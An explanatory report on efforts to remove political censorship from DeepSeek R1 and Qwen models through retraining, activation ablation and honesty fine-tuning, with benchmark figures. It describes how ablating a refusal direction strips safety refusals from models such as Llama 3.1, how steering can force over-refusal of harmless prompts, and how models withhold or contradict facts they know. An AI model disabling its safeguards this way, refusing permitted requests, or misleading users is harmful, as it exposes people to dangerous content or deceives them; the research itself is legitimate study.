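### The two sets of training examples

Microsoft trained the model on about 460,000 examples. Roughly 350,000 of them, in several languages, were about subjects that R1 censors, nearly nine times as many examples as Perplexity used. Microsoft's team turned keywords for these subjects into questions and translated the questions. R1 and some of Microsoft's internal models then answered them.

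The other 110,000 came from the public training data of Tulu 3, an open model from the US-based Allen Institute for AI. They cover safety and "non-compliance", which includes requests that a model should turn down for reasons other than danger, such as a false assumption in the request. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the documentation on its Azure cloud platform, R1 wrote the reasoning and final answers for both sets, so Microsoft used only the requests from Tulu 3.

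R1 could serve as the teacher even though it censors the political questions and complies with many harmful requests. A change of prompt is enough to make it answer nearly all of the political questions. Microsoft could have used such a prompt, or it could have had R1 try each question several times and discarded the bad attempts. Microsoft does not explain in its documentation which method it used.

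R1's freed answers seem somewhat more accurate than R1 1776's, so training R1 on them would probably introduce fewer new mistakes, like the false biography that R1 1776 gave of the dissident Qin Yongmin. But the new model would also pick up any official slant in those answers.

Outsiders can't check either possibility, because Microsoft has not published the 350,000 examples. According to a data summary from Microsoft (2025), the company finished collecting the data and began training on it in March 2025, and some of the data was AI-generated. The summary includes no sample questions or list of subjects. The Tulu 3 requests are public, but R1's new replies to them are not.

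### Answers on censored subjects

Microsoft tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on subjects that R1 censors. It measured how many prompts each model answered. It also gave the answers a "satisfaction" score from 0 to 4 for how well they addressed the question.

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

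The summary in Microsoft's documentation mistakenly states that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples". The results table labels the same figure "% uncensored", so the model answered 99.3% of the prompts.

R1 itself scored 30.7%, although it should score close to zero if the measure is, as Microsoft describes it, the share of previously blocked prompts that a model now answers. Microsoft probably chose subjects that R1 tends to censor without checking that R1 censored every prompt in every language. R1 censors much less in some languages, such as Farsi, than in Chinese.

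The two retrained models differ by only about seven prompts out of 3,300, so they answered about equally often. The gap in satisfaction is much larger. Microsoft thinks its model gave more relevant responses, which may be right, but the company wrote both the training questions and the test. If it used the same keywords for both, MAI-DS-R1 was trained on questions much like those in the test, while R1 1776 was not. The satisfaction score also measures relevance, not truth, so an answer full of mistakes could still score 4.

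Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether people or language models did the scoring, and the choice of judge can affect the results. SpeechMap, a public project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, compared two judges when it replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper Grok-4.1-fast. The switch changed about 5% of the verdicts on 569,000 responses, and nearly all of the changes involved the "evasive" category. The average score across all models barely changed, but one small Microsoft model's score rose by more than ten percentage points. A different judge could easily reverse the order of MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 on the share of prompts answered, but it could not plausibly account for the rise from 31% to 99%.

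### Refusals of harmful requests

For safety, Microsoft used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and counted how often each model produced the harmful material. R1 did so for 44.1% of the requests, R1 1776 for 48.1% and MAI-DS-R1 for 20.9%. Microsoft reports rates for each type of request, which convert to these numbers of harmful answers:

| Type of request | Requests | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
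|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | 80 | 60 | 63 | 21 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 320 | 141 | 154 | 67 |

More than half of the improvement over R1 comes from copyright requests, where the harm is reproducing protected text such as song lyrics. Excluding those requests, the rate still falls from 34% to 19%. The improvement is large for illegal activities and for chemical and biological threats but small for cybercrime, where MAI-DS-R1 still complied with 20 of 52 requests.

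A reasoning model can write out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so Microsoft graded the reasoning separately. It found harmful material in 39.4% of R1's reasoning, 32.5% of R1 1776's and 13.4% of MAI-DS-R1's. On cybercrime, though, MAI-DS-R1's reasoning was harmful in 16 cases and R1 1776's in 11. The comparison with R1 1776 is uncertain because Microsoft recorded 67 parse errors (cases where its software could not process something) for that model's reasoning and none for MAI-DS-R1's.

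HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Microsoft's documentation for MAI-DS-R1 includes no test for such unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, which covers a later reasoning model, describes a training reward that treats both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects.

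### Mathematics in Chinese and other abilities

MAI-DS-R1 scored about the same as R1 on most tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. R1 scored 86.7%, R1 1776 scored 86.3% and MAI-DS-R1 scored 87.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. All three scored 73.3% on AIME 2024.

R1 1776 did clearly worse than R1 on one of Microsoft's tests, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in Chinese. R1 scored 88.0%, R1 1776 79.6% and MAI-DS-R1 90.0%, so R1 1776 solved 21 fewer problems than R1. On the English version of the same problems, all three models scored about 97%. Microsoft ran more than a dozen tests, so one sizable gap is less surprising than it would be in a single test, but an 8-point drop is large for problems this easy.

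Perplexity's own mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, are in English, so they would not have revealed a problem in Chinese. The cause is unclear, but Perplexity's examples may have contained too little good reasoning in Chinese, whereas Microsoft had R1 write the reasoning for a large multilingual set.

MAI-DS-R1 also scored 63.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with R1's 53.1%, although neither training set was aimed at programming. Microsoft limited each response to 8,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. R1 often reasons at great length and may have run out of space. If the new training shortened the model's reasoning, more answers would fit within the limit, and the score would rise without any gain in programming skill.

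### Changing the two kinds of refusal separately

Microsoft's results are good evidence that a developer can reduce political censorship and increase safety refusals in the same model. If R1 had a single general tendency to refuse, training it to answer political questions would also have made it comply with more harmful requests. R1 1776 gives some further support, because Perplexity removed nearly all the political censorship and harmful answers rose only from 141 to 154, a difference that could well be chance.

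Fine-tuning can remove political censorship while adding safety refusals because the model is trained on thousands of questions about Chinese politics paired with full answers, and thousands of dangerous requests paired with refusals, so it can learn to respond according to the subject. R1 may also have been an easy case because its political censorship consists mostly of stock official statements, which are quite different from ordinary safety refusals.

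Microsoft did not report results for a version trained on only one of the two sets, so it is not certain what each contributed. The political examples may have weakened R1's safety refusals a little, while the Tulu 3 examples strengthened them by more. Or R1's careful reasoning in the political examples may have helped with safety. Training two more copies of R1, one on each set, would settle this, but only Microsoft has all the data.

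The tests also leave out the hardest cases, where a request is both political and arguably dangerous. For example, an activist might ask how to get around a government's internet blocks, or how to organize a protest without the police finding out. A Chinese censor would object to these requests on political grounds, but a cautious safety rule might also prohibit them as help with cybercrime or other illegal activity. MAI-DS-R1 could therefore still refuse them for safety reasons even if its political censorship were gone. Liu and colleagues' requests for help with lawful political activity would be a good way to test this.

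### Outside evidence

All the results for MAI-DS-R1 above come from Microsoft, which had an interest in showing that its product was better than both R1 and Perplexity's model. Independent tests of MAI-DS-R1 seem scarce. The weights are public, so other researchers could repeat the HarmBench test. They couldn't repeat the political test without Microsoft's prompts, but they could use the 10,030 questions from *R1dacted* instead.

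One outside test casts some doubt on Microsoft's figure for R1 1776. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese. In Microsoft's test, it failed to answer only about 30 of 3,300 prompts across 11 languages. If the prompts were divided equally among the languages, 300 were in Chinese, so even if every failure was in Chinese, R1 1776 failed on only about a tenth of the Chinese prompts.

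Requests for critical essays may be harder for the model than Microsoft's prompts. Or xlr8harder may have tested the faulty quantized copy that Perplexity's service ran for a time. If the type of request is the reason, MAI-DS-R1 might also score below 99.3% on requests for critical essays.

A model can also answer every question and still favor the Chinese government's view. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined models from ten companies, including some built by other developers on Chinese models. They found the government's framing in models from all ten companies. They also describe earlier tests in which copies of DeepSeek's models kept this framing after developers had removed the refusals. This does not prove that MAI-DS-R1 has the same slant, but Microsoft's tests could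 easily have missed one. In those tests, an answer about Tibet that dwells on new roads and schools would count as uncensored, and it could score highly for relevance if the question was about life there.

Few people now seem to use MAI-DS-R1. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page shows that no provider has offered the model through that marketplace since December 12, 2025, though the weights are still on Hugging Face. MAI-DS-R1 learned from answers written by DeepSeek's model, but Microsoft has since moved away from that approach. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which announced the company's own reasoning model in June, states that the company does not distill from other labs.

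## Removing censorship by editing a model's internals

Perplexity and Microsoft changed R1's political answers by training it on tens or hundreds of thousands of new ones. Other researchers have found a method that takes fewer resources and needs no new answers. They look for a signal inside the model that accompanies censorship, then remove or reverse that signal. Nearly all the published experiments used models much smaller than R1.

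Editing a model's internals adds no new answers, so it can't pass on another model's mistakes, as Perplexity's retraining may have done. It also can't supply missing facts, and it can damage knowledge the model already has. After one such edit, a model stopped refusing questions about Chinese history but made up history in its answers.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model represents each piece of a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises many times before producing the next word. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, the activations are different for every prompt.

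A list of numbers can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a space. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further a point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. To find a direction for political sensitivity, researchers give the model some prompts about subjects like Tiananmen Square and others about comparable but harmless subjects. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other.

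Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) on the sensitive prompts and (1, 2) on the harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0). Researchers scale this to a length of 1, which gives the direction v = (1, 0).

Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the list of activations before the edit, h' is the list afterwards, and α sets the strength of the edit. The term h·v, found by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results, measures how far h lies along v. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, then h·v is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The edit subtracts 3 × (1, 0), leaving (0, 4). This removes the political signal without changing the second number, which might represent something unrelated, like the language of the prompt.

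If α is greater than 1, the edit subtracts more of the signal than was there, which reverses it. Researchers can also add or subtract a chosen amount of v regardless of what h contains. This is called activation steering, and it is unrelated to narrative steering, where a model promotes an official account. Someone can also make an ablation permanent by building it into the model's weights, then publish the edited model.

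In a real model, v has thousands of numbers, few of them exactly zero, so it can easily include more than the researchers intended. If the sensitive prompts are all about China and the harmless ones are not, the difference between the averages will partly represent China itself. Removing it could then affect what the model can recall about China, so researchers try to match the two sets of prompts closely.

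### Turning thought suppression up and down

In *Steering the CensorShip*, published in April 2025, Cyberey and Evans looked for the signal behind thought suppression, R1's tendency to skip its reasoning on sensitive questions. They used three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. It used a refusal phrase in only 32% of its answers to the sensitive prompts. Many of the other answers were close to the Chinese government's position.

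These rates are surprising because Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the questions they asked. A line break may explain the difference. DeepSeek recommends starting the model's reply with the marker that opens its reasoning, followed by a line break, which makes the model reason. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the marker and let the model generate the rest. If Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice, their models could not skip the reasoning. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why Perplexity found so much censorship in a distilled model that looked almost uncensored in *R1dacted*.

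Cyberey and Evans used the same detail to measure thought suppression. After the opening marker, the model writes a single line break if it is going to reason and a double one if it is going to skip the reasoning. Their score is the probability of the double break minus the probability of the single one, so 1 means the model is certain to skip and −1 means it is certain to reason. They computed a direction from the activations, giving more weight to prompts with scores near either extreme.

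Subtracting this direction from the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model made it more likely to reason, and adding the direction made it more likely to skip reasoning. At settings in between, the model was about equally likely to do either. Anyone who finds this direction in order to remove censorship could therefore also use it to make the model censor more.

The researchers measured the change in reasoning but gave only examples of the political answers. In one, the edited model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. Another example was about Taiwan. Before editing, the model gave the official position that Taiwan is part of China. After a mild edit it acknowledged that the issue was complex, and after a stronger one it recognized Taiwan as an independent nation. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, the stronger edit did more than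 uncover a suppressed fact. Whoever edits the model chooses the strength of the edit, and that choice affects the political position the model takes.

Cyberey and Evans also tested ordinary refusals in eight models that do not write out their reasoning. They computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests and found that they could use it to reduce or increase refusals. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, subtracting the direction reduced the average probability of refusing a harmful request from 92% to 11%, and adding it raised the average probability of refusing a harmless one from 1% to 93%. The technique is not specific to political censorship, so an edit meant to remove only political refusals may also weaken safety refusals.

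### Political edits and safety refusals

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) extended Cyberey and Evans's method to three Qwen models, trying to remove only political refusals. They work for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models. They used 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests, and another language model judged the responses. It counted propaganda, changes of subject and feigned ignorance as refusals, which made the test broader than a search for apologies.

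| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Safety refusals before | Safety refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

The researchers suggest that the large model represents the two kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones represent them in much the same way. But even in the large model, the result depended on how they computed the direction. Of the eight versions of the edit they tried, four brought political refusals below 35%, but three of those also reduced safety refusals to between 81% and 84%. The fourth, successful version used a broader set of prompts, including mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, and a method that gives less weight to directions in which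 the activations vary anyway. It also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%, although scores on the other five tests changed by less than four points.

The model still refused 24% of the political prompts, which is not necessarily a failure. The prompts seem to come from the collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected for triggering too many ordinary safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues accept that some of the prompts could incite insurrection, and they consider a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable. The edited model's rate is below that range, so the edit may have removed some ordinary caution along with the censorship.

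They then reversed the edit to make the large model refuse more, using questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. The unedited model refused 25% of them. Adding the direction raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in refusals of general prompts. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts as well.

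The direction came from prompts about China, but it made the model refuse questions about the European Union and Britain. Someone who wanted a model to avoid politics could therefore get much of that behavior without writing new training examples. It would be harder to make the model refuse questions about only one government or promote a particular official account, and the experiment tested neither.

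García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the edited model's political answers were true.

### Ablation in four models

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026) examined what edited models write in place of a refusal. Greg Frank, now chief scientist of MACE AI, studied nine open-weight models from five developers and ablated a political direction in four of them. The DeepSeek model was the distilled version with 7 billion parameters, not the full R1.

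Frank first checked whether the models represent political sensitivity. A simple classifier could use the activations of any of the nine models to tell sensitive prompts from harmless ones with 100% accuracy. But it did equally well at telling prompts about food from prompts about technology, and at separating prompts that Frank had divided at random. With 48 prompts and thousands of activations for each, a classifier can nearly always find some pattern that separates the two groups.

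For a harder test, Frank trained the classifier on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth, such as Tibet or Hong Kong. It was right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models tested, so the models do represent political sensitivity in general. One of the eight was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which nobody had trained to follow Chinese content rules. Recognizing a sensitive subject is therefore separate from censoring it, so an edit could in principle stop the censorship without removing the recognition.

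Frank reports that ablation produced factual answers in three of the four models: Phi-4-mini, DeepSeek's distilled model and GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu. The gain was small, though, because these models mostly answered factually before the edit. DeepSeek's model, for example, had refused only two of 48 prompts. In a smaller sample, human reviewers classified 32 answers from before the edit and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, partly factual ones rose from 5 to 7, and answers that evaded the question in an official style fell from 6 to 4. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

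Qwen3-8B had more censorship to remove, and the edit went badly wrong. Frank collected 96 of its answers at several strengths of ablation:

| Type of answer after ablation | Share of Qwen3-8B's answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% |
| Wrong date | 20% |
| General text that lost the subject | 14% |
| Incoherent text | 19% |
| Official evasion | 1% |
| Accurate | 1% |

The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism of the government and then punished the critics. Frank puts invented content at 72% and describes it as wrong events and wrong dates, but those two categories add up to only 59%, so the 72% probably also includes the general text. None of the 96 answers was a refusal, so counting only refusals would have made the edit look completely successful.

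Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the political direction also carries facts about the subject. Removing the signal that a question is about Tiananmen would then also remove the facts that Tiananmen is in China and the protests took place in 1989. The strength of the edit probably contributed too, because the percentages combine mild and strong edits, and Frank found that the strongest made the model's writing less coherent.

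### Small prompt sets and directions that do not transfer

Frank's results depended heavily on the prompts used to compute the direction. Ablating a direction computed from prompts about Tiananmen alone reduced refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. Ablating one computed from eight political subjects reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on a wider set of 72 prompts only from 17 to about 13. This was slightly better than the controls, in which Frank ablated directions for unrelated qualities, such as sentiment and formality, and the number of refusals changed by no more than two.

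The test behind the drop from 100% to zero was also flawed, because Frank had already used half of its eight Tiananmen prompts to choose the strength of the edit. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts, two about Tiananmen and eight on other political subjects, and concluded that the result held. But the unedited model had refused none of those ten prompts, so the second test could not show whether the edit removes refusals. At two of the settings, the edited model refused one prompt that the unedited model had answered.

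Another part of the study shows that small prompt sets can be misleading. Frank asked 46 models about sensitive Chinese subjects and comparable Western ones, such as the shootings at Kent State University. Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones with eight prompts of each kind, but nine points more often with 32.

Frank also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. Applying Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B reduced refusals from five out of 48 to four. The two models' directions were almost exactly perpendicular, as two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be. Frank could not try this with the DeepSeek or Microsoft models because their lists of activations are shorter than Qwen's. The evidence against transfer comes from one pair of models, but there is no obvious reason to expect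 separately trained models to arrange their activations alike. Editing a new model would probably require computing a new direction, which takes only a few dozen prompts.

In four of the five models Frank compared, the political direction was close to perpendicular to the same model's direction for harmful requests. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the two directions were nearly the same when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts and much less alike with a broader set. The result for the four models fits Microsoft's success in reducing political refusals while increasing safety refusals, but separate directions don't guarantee that editing one behavior will leave the other unchanged. García-Ferrero and colleagues weakened safety refusals in their two small Qwen models with a political edit. Their direction distinguished prompts the model refused from prompts it answered, whereas Frank's distinguished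 sensitive subjects from harmless ones, so theirs may have included more of what all refusals have in common.

### What a count of refusals misses

Frank also put 16 Chinese-language questions about sensitive subjects to four Qwen models of varying generations and sizes. Google's Gemini then rated each answer for narrative steering, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average narrative steering |
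|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to zero between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, while narrative steering rose to the maximum. The models' answers followed the official line more uniformly, so anyone who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models.

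This is thin evidence of a trend. The 25% is four answers, and the rate was only 6% in the previous generation. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripted statements that Gemini also classified as close to refusals. Gemini may also overstate narrative steering. In a separate check, it classified 43 answers as official evasion, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14.

Frank has better evidence for the more general point that a model can censor without refusing. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of those from DeepSeek's distilled model, though neither model ever refused. GLM-4-9B had the highest refusal rate, 12%, but also the highest share of accurate answers, 88%.

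Tests of decensoring have the same problem. If an edit removes only the refusals, the model may give the official account instead, and counting refusals would make this look like an improvement.

### Where the refusals come from

In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026), Frank looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal. One of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another, seems to act as a trigger. It concentrates on the sensitive word in a political prompt, but on punctuation in a matched harmless prompt. Later heads strengthen the signal toward refusal. When Frank disabled the trigger, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less.

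But disabling one head is not enough to stop a model refusing. Frank tested this with harmful requests in Phi-4-mini, which has a similar trigger. In the sample that people checked, the unedited model refused all 33 requests. It still refused 32 with the trigger disabled, but only 8 when Frank intervened on ten heads spread through the model. Refusal seems to depend on many components. This helps explain why editing a direction, which can affect all of them at once, works better than disabling a single part.

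Frank also repeated the political edit on Qwen3-8B at a range of strengths. Refusals of Tiananmen prompts again fell from 100% to zero as the edit became stronger. But Tiananmen was the only one of 15 political subjects that the unedited model refused every time, and the model refused only 9 of all 120 prompts. Language models classified some of the new answers as factual and others as evasive. Frank treats this classification as exploratory because human reviewers had confirmed only the distinction between refusing and not refusing. If the classification is correct, the made-up history in the March study may have been partly caused by editing too strongly.

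In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), Bryan Sanchez used Frank's findings to try a different kind of edit. He left the model's parameters unchanged and trained an add-on that adjusts the activations just before the model chooses its next word. The add-on has 786,432 parameters, compared with billions in the Qwen3 models he used.

Sanchez wrote 31 true statements on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and false alternatives that matched the official account. He trained the add-on to make the true statements more probable than the false ones for 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16. He repeated this with five random divisions of the facts, three sizes of model and two designs of add-on. The models learned all 15 training facts every time. On the test facts, they gave the true statement a higher probability than the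 false one in 11% to 39% of cases on average, compared with 6.5% without the add-on.

This apparent modest success may not be real, because the 6.5% baseline is doubtful. When Sanchez ran the unedited 8-billion-parameter model normally, it ranked the true statement higher for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%. Random halves of the same list should also average about 45%. The lower figure may come from the simplified calculation he used to train the add-on. If 45% is the right baseline, the add-on did not improve the model's performance on new facts.

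The main experiments also used models that had not been through post-training, so if a model assigned a higher probability to a false statement than to a true one, this might reflect the original training text more than any censorship added later. And a model that assigns a higher probability to a true statement will not necessarily write it. Sanchez compared written answers from a post-trained model on only three questions. The answer about Tiananmen became more informative. The answer about Xinjiang gained a reference to counter-terrorism and official statements. Sanchez considers this more direct, but the Chinese government also cites counter-terrorism to justify its policies there.

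### DeepSeek R1 Slim

In November 2025, Multiverse Computing released DeepSeek R1 Slim, an edited version of the full R1, which it announced in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Multiverse's main aim was to make R1 cheaper to run. It removed more than 300 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and says this halves the memory the model needs.

Multiverse used tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics that represents a large table of numbers as a set of smaller, linked tables. This lets engineers find and discard the parts that contribute least to the model's answers. The company says it also located and removed the weights that store R1's political restrictions. It then retrained the smaller model to recover lost accuracy, a step it calls healing.

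The announcement doesn't give enough detail to show which of these steps changed the political answers. Retraining alone can remove R1's censorship, as Perplexity and Microsoft demonstrated, so the healing may have caused some or all of the change, depending on the examples Multiverse used. Later work by the company's researchers also casts doubt on the idea that particular weights store the restrictions. When García-Ferrero and colleagues examined the refusal direction in their large Qwen model, its ten largest numbers accounted for only 1.9% of the total. This finding concerns activations in a different model, not R1's weights, but it suggests that refusals are spread widely.

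Multiverse tested for censorship with a small set of questions and had another language model judge the answers, though it describes the tests as extensive. The announcement includes example answers but no scores. Outside researchers doubted that these tests could show that all the censorship was gone. A short list of questions can easily miss obscure subjects, and an AI judge may not detect omissions in a fluent answer. Compression is another reason for caution, given what quantization did to Perplexity's smaller model.

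Multiverse also says that R1's safety protections remain intact, but gives no results. It offers the model through its own service and Amazon's marketplace, so outsiders could test both claims by sending the model the *R1dacted* questions and a standard set of harmful requests.

### Edited versions of newer models

Multiverse Computing has also released an "uncensored" version of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that García-Ferrero and colleagues studied. The company says the model no longer refuses political questions and is as safe and capable as before. The researchers' results broadly support this, apart from the lower score on engineering questions, but those results also come from Multiverse.

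Outside tests of edited models don't always focus on politics. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that a third-party ablated copy of a recent DeepSeek model kept its general abilities but refused almost no harmful requests. Such a copy could still censor political answers, because a model can censor without refusing, as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models do.

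## Honesty training on unrelated subjects

When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but described the wrong events. Either it had never learned the right ones, or the edit had cut off its access to them. We can't use the retrained versions of R1 to determine what a censored model already knew, because Perplexity and Microsoft trained on the censored subjects and could have taught their models new facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning censored Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. One of the models then revealed nearly three times as many facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong.

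### How the researchers chose and scored the questions

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Liu Xiaobo and the Great Leap Forward. The researchers instructed it to rarely name the subject directly, because models often refuse questions that contain the name. Qwen3-32B then answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 for false to 100 for correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, taking at most ten per subject. They used ten questions to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

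A refusal scored 50 at this stage, so the selection favored questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over questions it refused. The researchers preferred questions that a model sometimes answers truthfully. They point out that with questions the model always refuses, starting scores would have been much lower and simply removing refusals would have looked like the best method. The starting scores therefore depend on this choice of questions and don't measure the models' general honesty about China. Using Qwen3-32B's own worst questions should also have made it look worse than other models, but it still had the highest starting score of the five censored models in the study.

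The researchers checked the answers against a list of facts for each question. To make the lists, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and GPT-5.2 extract the factual claims from those responses. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, the facts include that he was one of the main drafters of Charter 08 and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

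Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100 and labeled each fact as stated, contradicted or left out in each answer. The researchers counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it across the ten answers. GPT-4.1-mini revealed 98% of the facts, as expected, because the facts came from its own answers.

### What honesty training changed

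Each training example is a short conversation. The model first either behaves normally or follows instructions to deceive the user. The user then asks whether the previous answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to reply truthfully. In a similar set the researchers also tried, the model poses as a mechanic and tells a driver not to worry about grinding brakes and a soft pedal. Qwen3-32B wrote the examples that worked best. The researchers trained on up to 5,000 examples at a time, and most training runs needed only one graphics processor.

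| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts revealed over ten answers | 26.5% | 73.2% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Facts contradicted over ten answers | 43.8% | 20.2% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Facts stated in an average answer | 14.1% | 52.3% | 44.9% | 55.4% |
| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 45.4% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
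| Refusals | 17.6% | 0.9% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Honesty score (0 to 100) | 17.2 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 52.0 |

The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, went from revealing about 26% of the facts to 73%. Little of this gain came from the fall in refusals, since among answers that weren't refusals, the average answer stated about 17% of the facts before training and 53% after. Qwen3-32B improved by less than nine percentage points, though it had less room to improve.

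Falsehoods were harder to remove. After training, 37% of the smaller model's answers still contradicted at least one fact, and no method in the study eliminated falsehoods from either model. Zero may be too strict a standard, because GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a fact in 4% of its answers, but the honesty-trained models had far higher rates. Ablating the smaller model's refusal direction, which removes only refusals, did worse, with 58% of answers contradicting a fact.

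Casademunt and colleagues put the same 90 questions to three of the largest models, none of which they fine-tuned. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, had a starting honesty score of 15.3. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 26.9, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 27.1. Prompting techniques worked better than honesty training on Qwen3-32B, and they raised the share of facts that R1-0528 revealed from 26% to about 90%.

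### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

An honesty example about dangerous brakes cannot teach a model that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08, so the smaller model must already have learned such facts. Something in its training must also have taught it to withhold or contradict them. A Qwen model wrote the honesty examples, so the facts can't have come from an American model.

Some of the facts are easier to guess than others. One question is why an incident in the Hong Kong metro on 31 August 2019 became a focus for rumors and distrust, and one of the facts is that videos of it circulated widely on social media. A model that had become more likely to criticize the Chinese authorities could guess that without recalling anything about the incident. The 73% may therefore slightly overstate the model's knowledge. But guessing is a poor explanation for names, dates and documents, and is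 unlikely to account for an increase of 47 percentage points.

The models' judgments of their own answers are further evidence. The researchers showed each censored model answers it had given earlier, presented as the work of another model, and asked whether they were accurate. They left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers a judge catches and the share of truthful ones it accepts, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83%.

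When the researchers instead asked the smaller model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it scored 34%, which is worse than guessing. It admitted a problem with 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones, though the second figure is rough because the model gave few truthful answers. The model is not simply ignorant of the subject, because it can recognize a false statement as another model's mistake.

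This helps interpret Frank's result. Qwen3-8B is a different model from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but belongs to the same family, so it probably also contained the facts about Tiananmen and lost access to them when Frank edited its activations. R1 1776's false claims about Qin Yongmin fit the same pattern, since R1 had the correct facts.

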